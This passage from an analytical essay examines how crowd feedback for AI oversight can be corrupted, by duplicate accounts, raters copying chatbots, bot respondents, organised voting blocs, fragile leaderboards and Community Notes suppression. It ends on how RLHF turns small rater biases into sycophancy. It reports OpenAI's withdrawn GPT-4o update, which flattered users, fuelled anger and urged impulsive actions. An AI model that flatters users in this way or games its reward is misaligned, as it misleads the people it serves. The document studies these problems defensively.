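Stronger identity checks make it harder to obtain many accounts, but they don't guarantee careful answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center test of such checks on 11,114 people who had taken an online survey in November 2024. 49% agreed to give their name and address, and Pew could match 36% of the full sample to a register of US voters.

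Mercer compared this with two other ways of screening people. The first was trap questions about things that were almost certainly untrue of them, such as having visited the International Space Station. The second was a commercial prescreening service that checked people's answers and devices. One measure of quality was the share of people who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon things. Another was the share who gave a nonsensical, irrelevant or probably AI-written answer to an open question.

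| Screening | Respondents removed | "Yes" to 10 or more | Poor written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Commercial prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Name and address match | 64% | 12% | About 12% |

Matching names to voter records made the first measure worse. Among people who refused to give their details, 3% said "yes" to almost everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Many honest people evidently withheld their details for privacy, while some dishonest people gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

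The fall from 7% to 1% was almost guaranteed, because a person who says "yes" to everything will fail a trap question almost by definition. The improvement in written answers is better evidence that the trap questions worked. The test covered careless and dishonest answering but not duplicate accounts. A name check could still stop one person from voting 41 times, because that person would need 41 convincing identities.

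Privacy probably matters more in AI oversight than in an ordinary poll, because a useful report may include a private conversation about someone's health or employer. The operator could ask a separate organisation to check identities and pass on only a random number for each person. Participants would have to trust that organisation, and people without suitable documents would still be left out.

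#### Fees, invitations and reputation

A refundable deposit makes duplicate accounts more expensive without requiring people to give their names. At $5 each, 41 accounts would tie up $205, which the attacker would lose if caught by the operator. But $5 is an obstacle for some people, even if it is trivial for others. A company that asked customers to pay a deposit before reporting its chatbot's mistakes would probably hear from very few of them. Small deposits seem better suited to paid raters, because the operator can withhold the money from their first earnings.

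Invitations leave a useful record of who vouched for whom, but people tend to invite others like themselves, so participants' errors may be more alike. San Diego's invitation-only board also shows that invitations can quickly turn an open crowd into a small team. That may be the right choice for dangerous material, as long as the operator stops describing the result as the public's view.

Reputation is useful only if it depends on the quality of people's work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a study whose participants, recruited on two sites, all had approval rates above 98%, meaning that earlier employers had accepted almost everything they submitted. Because almost everyone's approval rate was excellent, employers could learn very little from it. On one of the sites, Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants were on closely related internet addresses. Some may have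 shared a workplace or network, but so many matches suggest that some people were running several accounts.

### When raters ask a chatbot

Duplicate accounts give one person many votes. AI assistance can have a similar effect, because many real people may submit answers from the same chatbot.

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a text-summarising task. Chatbots can summarise text well, so the estimate is weak evidence about other kinds of work. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

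*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-written answers in those run after 2022. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers about this problem without asking them not to use AI, and 9 of the 155 who completed the questionnaire said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

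The choice of platform makes a big difference to how many participants appear to use AI. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two sites in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants for AI use on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. They relied on clues such as pasted text and could not confirm each case, but doubtful cases are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

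*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and compared the times of their messages with those of their 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

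The 1% could be too low, because three quarters of these workers also regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT. The figure helps explain why published estimates differ so much. Someone who asked a chatbot for help once in a thousand tasks counts as an AI user in a study of how many workers have used AI, but barely changes the result of a study of how many tasks were done with it.

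The average may understate the risk for AI feedback, because people used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and comparing two long answers is slow and fairly well paid. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check. Employers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and paid for all 60 in which the worker's chat showed that the instructions had forbidden AI.

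#### Raters that are not people

Some accounts have no person answering. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Automated agents made up 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. Most of these agents behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like modern AI. Differences in the quality of human respondents between types of platform affected data quality several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers did.

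In a trial, the detection method identified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that the study's lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in the result.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. People probably pay more attention with a researcher in the room, so the rate of false alarms online may be higher than 2.4%. Even so, the lowest estimates depend on the platform as well as the test, so an operator can't assume they apply to a new crowd.

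### How AI help makes errors alike

Two raters who copy the same chatbot will make the same mistake whenever it does. Suppose each rater copies it on a fraction a of items, chosen at random, and makes independent judgements on the rest. Suppose also that the chatbot and the people are equally accurate. The chance that two raters both copied is a², and only then do they share an error for this reason. The correlation between their errors is therefore:

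ρ = a²

With the formula for the effective number of raters, this shows what happens to a crowd of 1,000:

| Share of judgements copied | Error correlation | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 909 |
| 8% | 0.0064 | 135 |
| 34% | 0.12 | 9 |
| 84% | 0.70 | 1.4 |

The percentages come from the survey studies, but those studies counted different things, so the table only illustrates how the damage grows. It also assumes that people's own errors are independent, which they rarely are. If 1% of raters copy from a chatbot, the effect is hardly noticeable next to the mistakes people already share, but if a third do, a thousand raters are worth only about nine independent ones. The damage would be somewhat smaller if raters used several different chatbots, but Kohli's panel showed that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

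The usual quality checks can make the problem of automated answers worse. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that researchers have long treated careful, coherent answers as good data, and AI now produces such answers easily. A method that rewards agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, would also give extra weight to raters who copied the same chatbot. If that chatbot is the system under review or a closely related model, the developer may mistake its answers for human judgments and train the system on them.

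An operator can reduce AI use without treating every rater as a cheat. Asking people not to use AI is an easy first step. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 people they asked not to use it, compared with four of 50 in the original group, although a difference that small could be chance. They also asked several AI agents to take a survey, and the agents often identified themselves as AI or declined to continue. Disabling copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, but answer quality fell.

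Because a few people do most of the copying, it also makes sense to look for patterns across each rater's whole record. Removing the 21 heaviest users from Sehgal and colleagues' data would have cut AI assistance from 1% of submissions to 0.4%. Limiting how many items each person can judge has a similar effect and doesn't require the operator to identify anyone. It also shortens sessions, which may reduce the temptation to finish with a chatbot.

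### A checklist for operators

1. *Make contributions reversible.* Store each vote separately and calculate the totals from those records, so staff can remove one account's votes without disturbing anyone else's. If the votes train a model, keep a copy of the model from before that training. Deleting a bad vote from the data doesn't remove its effect from a model that has already learned from it.

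2. *Delay the effect of contributions where it is safe to do so.* Ratings for training can wait a week while staff look for suspicious patterns. A request to pause a dangerous agent can't wait, so it should take effect immediately and be easy for a trusted person to reverse.

3. *Limit the damage each account can do.* The San Diego attacker who broke 88 matches in about two minutes would have needed more than 17 hours under a limit of five an hour. An attacker can open more accounts, so new accounts also need a combined limit. For example, accounts less than a month old might together supply no more than 10% of the weight on any item.

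4. *Keep a log of who did what and when.* San Diego's investigators replayed the moves on video and spotted five attacking accounts. They then linked accounts that had logged in from the same internet addresses, which led them to two more. These records can expose honest people as well, so the operator should restrict access to them and delete identifying details after a fixed period.

5. *Send alerts to a person who can act at any hour.* The San Diego attacks happened overnight. An automatic ban on unusually fast users would have removed many defenders, who were rushing to repair the board, and missed two of the eight attacking accounts. A safer response is to freeze the affected part of the system until someone has looked at it.

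6. *Write a recovery plan that keeps honest raters.* Practise restoring a backup until it takes minutes. Tell participants what happened, pay them for honest work that the restoration erased, and give newcomers something useful to do while restrictions are in place. They could judge practice items, or cast votes that count once an experienced rater has checked a sample. Nobody has tested whether this would have saved the San Diego crowd, but it would at least have given new volunteers a way in.

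## Stopping an organised minority from deciding the result

Catching duplicate accounts doesn't stop 200 real people from agreeing how to vote and each casting the one vote they are allowed. This is ordinary campaigning and often healthy. Parents who want a chatbot to be stricter with children, for example, have every right to ask their friends to vote for that. It becomes a problem when an operator treats the result as the view of everyone who could have voted.

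### How small a bloc can be

Suppose 100,000 people can vote on a proposed rule for a chatbot, and 2% of them do. The proposal passes by 1,100 votes to 900. If another 201 opponents had voted, about 0.2% of eligible voters, it would have failed by 1,101 to 1,100.

If N people are eligible, a share t of them vote, and the winner leads by a share m of the votes cast, the number of extra voters needed to reverse the result is:

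bloc = N × t × m + 1

Here that is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.1, plus one, or 201. Converting 101 people who have already voted would also be enough, because each one removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

The number of people the bloc needs is proportional to both turnout and the winning margin. With the same ten-point margin and 50% turnout, it would need 5,001 people. With 2% turnout and a result of 1,010 to 990, it would need 21.

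Letting people choose what to rate helps a bloc even more. Suppose 2,000 raters each judge ten of a chatbot's 1,000 answers, so each answer gets 20 ratings on average. If 50 organised people join and can choose their items, they can all rate the same answer and outvote the other 20 raters, even if those 20 are unanimous. If the operator assigns items at random, each member has a 1% chance of receiving that answer, so it gets an average of 0.5 votes from the bloc. The bloc still casts about 2.4% of all votes, which could tip close decisions across a whole subject, such as vaccines, but it can no longer concentrate its votes on an answer it chooses.

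A minimum turnout is a common safeguard, but it can backfire because the bloc's own votes count toward it. If the vote above had required 2,200 participants, the original result would have been void, but the bloc's 201 votes would have raised turnout enough to make the reversed result valid.

Requiring a large majority makes it harder for a bloc to pass a proposal but easier to block one. Suppose a proposal has 1,300 supporters and 700 opponents. A bloc would need 601 people to defeat it under a simple majority, but only 167 if the proposal needs 60%. This may be acceptable when the existing rule is safe, but it works poorly when the proposal would fix something dangerous.

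### Two takeovers

In 2012 Walmart and a maker of energy strips promised that the rapper Pitbull would visit whichever of the chain's US stores gained the most "likes" on Facebook. Two writers urged people to send him to Kodiak, a town of about 6,000 on an island in Alaska. The Kodiak store's page collected about 70,000 likes, and Pitbull went. The campaign didn't need fake accounts, because the promoters let anyone vote for any store. Most people otherwise had no reason to vote, and the joke led thousands of them to choose the same store.

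In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter and was supposed to pick up its style from those conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it, blaming a coordinated attack by a small subset of users. Some of the worst posts were probably not learned at all, since Tay would repeat text when a user asked it to. Tay involved no vote, but it had a similar weakness. The people who talked to it most had the most influence over what it said, and nobody had checked whether they resembled the intended audience.

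The persistent minority in the Twitch Plays Pokémon votes on game mode and the streamers' audiences on r/place both had an advantage because each group's members shared an aim and were willing to keep turning up.

### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Public rankings of AI models let anyone vote, and their margins are narrow. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how many votes they would have to delete to change the winner. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

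In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes (0.003% of the data) moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another released a couple of months earlier.

In both deleted votes, the earlier version unexpectedly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The formula gives unexpected results more weight. If it gives a model a probability p of winning, a loss lowers the model's score in proportion to p, and a win raises it in proportion to 1 − p. A loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time therefore lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent, and 19 times as much as a win would have raised it.

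| Source of the results | Judge | Deletions that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) |
| NBA basketball | Final score | 17 of 109,892 (0.02%) |
| Web design arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) |

MT-bench, the most robust, uses 80 carefully designed questions. Huang and colleagues think expert judges and better questions probably explain the difference. The questions may matter more than the judges, because MT-bench was also fairly robust when an AI judged the answers. It also compares only six models, so it has fewer close rivals.

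I think the ease of reversing a near-tie is a problem for how people use the ranking, but not for the ranking as a whole. Near-ties ought to be easy to reverse. The two versions of GPT-4 had almost the same score, and the researchers find that rankings are more sensitive when scores are close. Basketball ratings are about as fragile as some of the AI leaderboards, and nobody concludes that the games are meaningless. The test also searches for the most damaging votes to remove, so losing two votes at random would almost never matter. But a developer who finishes first gets publicity that the developer in second place doesn't, even when two votes separate them.

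An operator can avoid creating that incentive by reporting a tie whenever deleting a tiny share of the votes would change the order. Researchers have also shown that people who vote with the aim of changing such rankings can shift the top places, which is another reason not to give much weight to a narrow lead.

#### Developers with better access

A developer can gain an advantage without casting any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before its Llama 4 release.

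Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 identical versions, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true score. If luck typically moves a score by ten points either way, the developer gains about 20 points without having a better version. Collecting fresh votes after the release would remove that luck, but the developer would still have learned which style the voters prefer.

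Access to the votes was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. This shows how useful the data is for doing well on the Arena, but not that the model became better at anything else.

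Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The leaderboard's organisers disputed the findings, replying that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing and that it was not unfair to the others if one chose to submit more. This reply addresses the complaint about access better than the complaint about hidden scores. Singh and colleagues recommend setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and publishing every score permanently. An operator could adopt both rules without settling the dispute.

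### Community Notes

Under most voting rules, a larger bloc has more influence. Bridging rules instead favour options that opponents agree on, and the largest one in use is Community Notes, on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets support from raters who usually disagree.

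The early pilot simply counted helpful ratings, and Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) describe it as vulnerable to polarised rating. Facebook and TikTok have since adopted versions of X's method. Meta publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, according to its *Community Notes* page.

#### The rating model

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the core of X's method. It predicts the rating r that a rater u will give to a note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

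r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is how generous ratings are overall.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- i_n is how helpful people find this note once the other terms have had their say. This is the note's score.
- f_u is the rater's position on the main line of disagreement among raters, with one camp below zero and the other above.
- f_n is the note's position on the same line. If the note and the rater are on the same side, the product of the two is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

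The program finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and infers the camps only from who agrees with whom. It also penalises large values, and the penalty on the i terms is five times the penalty on the f terms. When partisanship and quality could both explain a note's popularity, the program therefore tends to attribute it to partisanship. The basic rule publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

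For example, suppose 90 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (f_u = 1) rate two notes. To simplify the arithmetic, assume μ is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous, and ignore the penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall share | 90% | 80% |
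| f_n | −0.5 | 0 |
| i_n | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula must give 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0. Solving these gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5. For note B, both camps average 0.8, so i_n is 0.6 and f_n is zero. X would publish B and not A, even though A has more supporters.

In this simple case, the score is the average of the two camps' averages, minus μ. If another 1,000 left-leaning raters call note A helpful, the left's average is still 1 and the score is still 0.3, so a one-sided bloc can't get a note approved by adding more raters.

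An organised minority can still block a note, however. If ten more right-leaning raters call note B unhelpful, the right's average falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the score drops to exactly 0.4, which is too low to pass. Those ten people have blocked a note that 80 of 110 raters found helpful. Under a plain majority vote, blocking it would have taken 61 extra raters.

### How well the notes work

Earlier studies that Truong and colleagues cite generally found published notes accurate. The more serious problem is that X publishes few notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all of the almost 1.9 million notes that X had released by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X showed 12%. Raters agreed that 3% were unhelpful and never reached a verdict on the other 85%.

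Truong and colleagues cite a lower figure, 8.3% of all notes up to January 2025, probably because studies differ in which notes they count. They also cite a study of misleading posts that had an accurate note, which found that for 74% of them the note was never shown. Meta has reported publishing about 6% of notes.

Notes are also slow. In early 2025, half of those that succeeded did so within about five hours of being written, but more than 15 hours after the post itself, when many of its readers had already seen it. X began piloting a new scoring method that November after criticism of the delays, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

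#### Divisive subjects

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the line of disagreement that the program had found with independent measures of politics in 13 countries. The line matched the main political divide in all of them. Because the program worked as designed, it published fewer notes on subjects that split people along that divide.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes in the same period |
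|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams and impersonation were accepted far more often, at 39%. Some of the rejected election notes were presumably bad, so these figures don't show how many correct ones the rule blocked.

A case from 2026 gives clearer evidence. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI program that writes notes about US elections. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral race, based on screenshots of a results page taken while the Associated Press was updating it. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. People and AI programs submitted notes, but none passed the rating process.

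The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the midterm elections that NewsGuard studied. Coverage is also low in Meta's version. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

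#### Organised raters

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) documented an attempt to remove a note that had already reached helpful status. The account Shadow of Ezra had posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note correcting it was given that status about three hours later. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. CJR found at least 20 other such requests on this channel and one other. Notes can also lose support for ordinary reasons as more ratings arrive, so the timing suggests, but does not prove, that the request worked.

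Truong and colleagues used simulation to estimate how large a hostile group would have to be to block helpful notes. They ran X's published code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters, so they knew which notes deserved to pass. When about 20% of raters worked together against helpful notes from one side, the program published none of those notes and treated the other side's normally. If honest raters were polarised and mostly chose notes from one camp, as few as 5% of raters could block nearly all the notes they targeted.

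X removes raters whose votes match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked against small groups but failed against larger ones, because a large enough group can change the verdicts that the filter compares votes with.

These thresholds come from a model of raters, and X runs other defences on top of the core method. Even without saboteurs, the simulated system hid at least 30% of the helpful notes, so the sabotage made an existing tendency worse. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated groups can also fake agreement between camps. X has introduced countermeasures.

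An operator can watch for suppression by tracking how many notes pass on each side. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that passed fell from about 20% to 1%, a drop that would be hard to miss. But the operator would need an independent way to sort the notes by side, because the program's estimates of their leanings become less accurate under attack.

### When AI writes the notes

X opened the program to AI writers in September 2025 but left the ratings to people. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such writer for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, and they used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

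Raters of all leanings liked the AI notes better on average, by about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among left-leaning and neutral raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters more often said the AI notes had good sources and less often called them argumentative. But they also more often said the AI notes weren't needed, typically because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

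X nevertheless published a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%). AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score under the scoring method. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18). These figures measure whether raters found the notes helpful and do not directly test whether the notes were true.

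By the autumn of 2026, AI was writing most of the Community Notes that X published. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who are engineers at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their Community Writer program produced 52% of the notes that reached helpful status. DiResta's *Briefing* (2026) puts the figure for September at 55%, from six accounts that X runs. About 88% of all notes were still waiting for more ratings, a share that had barely changed in three years.

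Human raters still decide which notes appear, and Miller and colleagues present the AI notes as an addition to human ones. But raters can only approve or reject existing notes. In June, X's program drafted about 240,000 notes, of which about 3,600 succeeded, and few volunteers could compete with that. If the program tends to miss a certain kind of falsehood, raters will have few notes about it to vote on. An AI company that used its own model to draft criticisms of that model's answers would have the same problem, even if the voting were fair.

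### For and against bridging

Supporters of bridging have a strong case for using it against a large, one-sided crowd. Extra votes from the same side add almost nothing, so a streamer with a like-minded audience gains little by mobilising it. Bridging also gives writers a reason to use neutral language and sources that both sides accept. Despite the Los Angeles case, DiResta still thinks a correction from a mixed crowd can influence people who distrust official fact-checkers.

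Critics reply that agreement between camps does not guarantee truth. Bridging keeps a correct claim hidden for as long as one camp firmly rejects it, and a small part of that camp may be enough to block it. Both sides can also agree on something false. Because the method is based on one main divide, it may do nothing for a group that cuts across that divide. For example, blind users of a chatbot are a small minority in every political camp, so a rule that balances left against right will not detect when most other users outvote them.

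Which side has the better argument depends largely on what happens when people fail to agree. On X, a false post stays up without a note, which benefits whoever posted it. In a channel for AI feedback, the model would probably stay as it was. Leaving the model unchanged is reasonable when the proposal is to change how a chatbot discusses abortion, because a change that only one camp wants could make the other camp trust the system less. It would be reckless when someone reports that the chatbot explained how to make a poison. An expert should check such a report whether or not the raters agree.

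Bridging therefore belongs with questions of value, and when no proposal passes, the operator should publish how each camp voted.

### Choosing raters by lot

Bridging changes how votes count but still lets people decide whether to vote. *Sortition* addresses this self-selection by choosing people at random. The operator draws 1,000 names from the 100,000 people and asks only them to vote.

The bloc of 201 would then get about two of the 1,000 seats on average. Its chance of getting ten or more is about 1 in 20,000, and even ten would seldom change the result. If 55% of the population supports a proposal, a random panel of 1,000 will have a majority in favour about 99.9% of the time. A panel of 100 would have one only about 82% of the time, so small panels suit questions where the operator wants careful discussion more than an exact count.

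Those figures assume that everyone invited accepts. Suppose the operator invites 10,000 people at random, and every bloc member accepts but only one in ten of the others does. The panel will then have about 20 bloc members and roughly 1,000 others, so the bloc will make up about 2% of it. That is ten times the bloc's share of the population, but less than the 9% it had in the open vote. Paying people and keeping the task short should raise acceptance and shrink the bloc's advantage further.

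Random selection has drawbacks that an open vote avoids. It leaves out the person who has spent months studying one flaw, and most of those selected will know little about the question. It also needs a list of who is eligible. A company can draw from its customers' accounts, but someone with 41 accounts has 41 chances of selection, and people who are affected by the system without using it aren't on the list. Once outsiders know who is on a panel, they can lobby or pay its members, so the operator should keep the names private until the vote is over.

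Open participation can be combined with random selection. In the hospital example, volunteers draft the rules and a randomly selected panel of patients judges them. If the panel also hears from each proposal's strongest supporters and opponents, organised groups still influence what it discusses, but they have to persuade people who didn't volunteer.

A close result is unreliable even when the panel is drawn by lot. If a panel of 1,000 splits 510 to 490, a different draw could easily have reversed the result, so the operator should either keep the existing rule or ask a larger panel.

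## Training a model on pooled feedback

When people vote on a proposed rule, they can read and dispute the count before anyone acts on it. Training feedback goes into a reward model without that check. Even if every rater is a real person with one vote and no wish to cheat, training can turn a slight shared preference into a strong habit in the model, and pooling can produce a result that most raters would have voted against.

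### From one click to a changed model

Suppose a user describes a plan to open a café and asks a chatbot for comments. One answer praises the plan, while the other points out that the rent is higher than the expected income. A rater prefers the praise, and that click goes through four stages:

1. *Comparison.* The developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice, but often not the reason for it.
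2. *Pooled dataset.* The comparison joins thousands of others. The developer may know who made each one, but a standard reward model doesn't receive that information.
3. *Reward model.* Training raises the score of the answer that praises the café. The network scores answers by their content, so praise also gains a little in conversations that nobody has rated.
4. *Optimisation.* Many rounds of training against these scores make praise more common in the chatbot's own answers.

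A single rating has almost no effect on the finished chatbot. But if thousands of raters share a bias, the last stage of training can give the chatbot a much stronger version of it.

### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

Suppose raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. This bias would matter in a one-off vote only if the contest were close, but training a reward model on these choices turns it into a permanent score gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2, in favour of flattery.

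Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the version they started with, and a number β sets how strong the penalty is. In theory, the best response to this penalty is to multiply the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β). If flattering and frank answers start out equally likely, the odds of flattery after training are:

exp(gap / β) = (55/45)^(1/β)

| Penalty strength β | Flattering answers after training |
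|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

With β at 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. A weaker penalty allows bigger improvements but also magnifies the raters' bias. Real training only approximates this formula. Adding more raters wouldn't reduce the bias, as with other errors that raters share.

A simpler form of optimisation, called best-of-N, has the chatbot write N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If half the answers are flattering and the flattering ones always score slightly higher, the final answer is flattering 94% of the time with four attempts and 99.6% with eight. These percentages are the same however small the gap in scores is. In practice, answers also differ in other ways that affect the score, so the shift would be smaller.

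*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It calls the score gap a reward tilt, and measures it by having reward models score two replies to a user who states a mistaken view on a question with a known answer. One reply agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. If the agreeing reply scores higher, best-of-N should make the chatbot more sycophantic. The paper treats how often this tilt occurs as an empirical question, because a good reward model may reward accurate corrections. A developer can run the same test before training, which takes much less work than discovering the problem afterwards.

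### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew, shows how this can happen without an organised attack. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday the company began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

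According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that flattery lowers an answer's primary score by one point and raises its thumbs-up score by two. If the primary score has 80% of the weight and the thumbs-up score has 20%, flattery lowers the overall score by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, flattery raises the overall score by 0.2 points, so training rewards it even though users like it no more than before.

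OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its tests relied on similar evidence. It tried the model on a small number of users and measured their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. If people enjoy flattery in the moment, a flattering model will do well on a test that measures their approval. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive feedback from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

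This is the company's own early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from that signal. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem more broadly to too much focus on short-term feedback. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan and regret acting on it a year later.

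OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings look good. Other developers could do the same. At least one pre-release check should use something other than user approval, such as experts' judgements of whether the model corrects users' mistakes.

### What pooling does to disagreement

Sycophancy comes from a preference that many raters share. When raters disagree, training a reward model combines their preferences by some voting rule, and developers may not realise which one.

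In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard training ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none.

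Suppose users ask a chatbot whether to accept a job offer. Answer A recommends accepting it, B sets out both sides, and C declines to advise. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. The points are:

- A: 60 × 2 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 40 × 1 = 40

B wins, although 60 of the 100 prefer A to B.

The Bradley–Terry formula produces this result because training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts each answer's actual number of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the higher score. Strong optimisation would then make the chatbot give answer B nearly every time.

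This may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. But B wins only because C, which nobody ranks first, is included. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. The weak answers in a dataset can therefore affect which of the strong ones wins. The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited data and compares every pair equally often, so the result in a real dataset also depends on which pairs the raters saw.

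#### Losing how much people care

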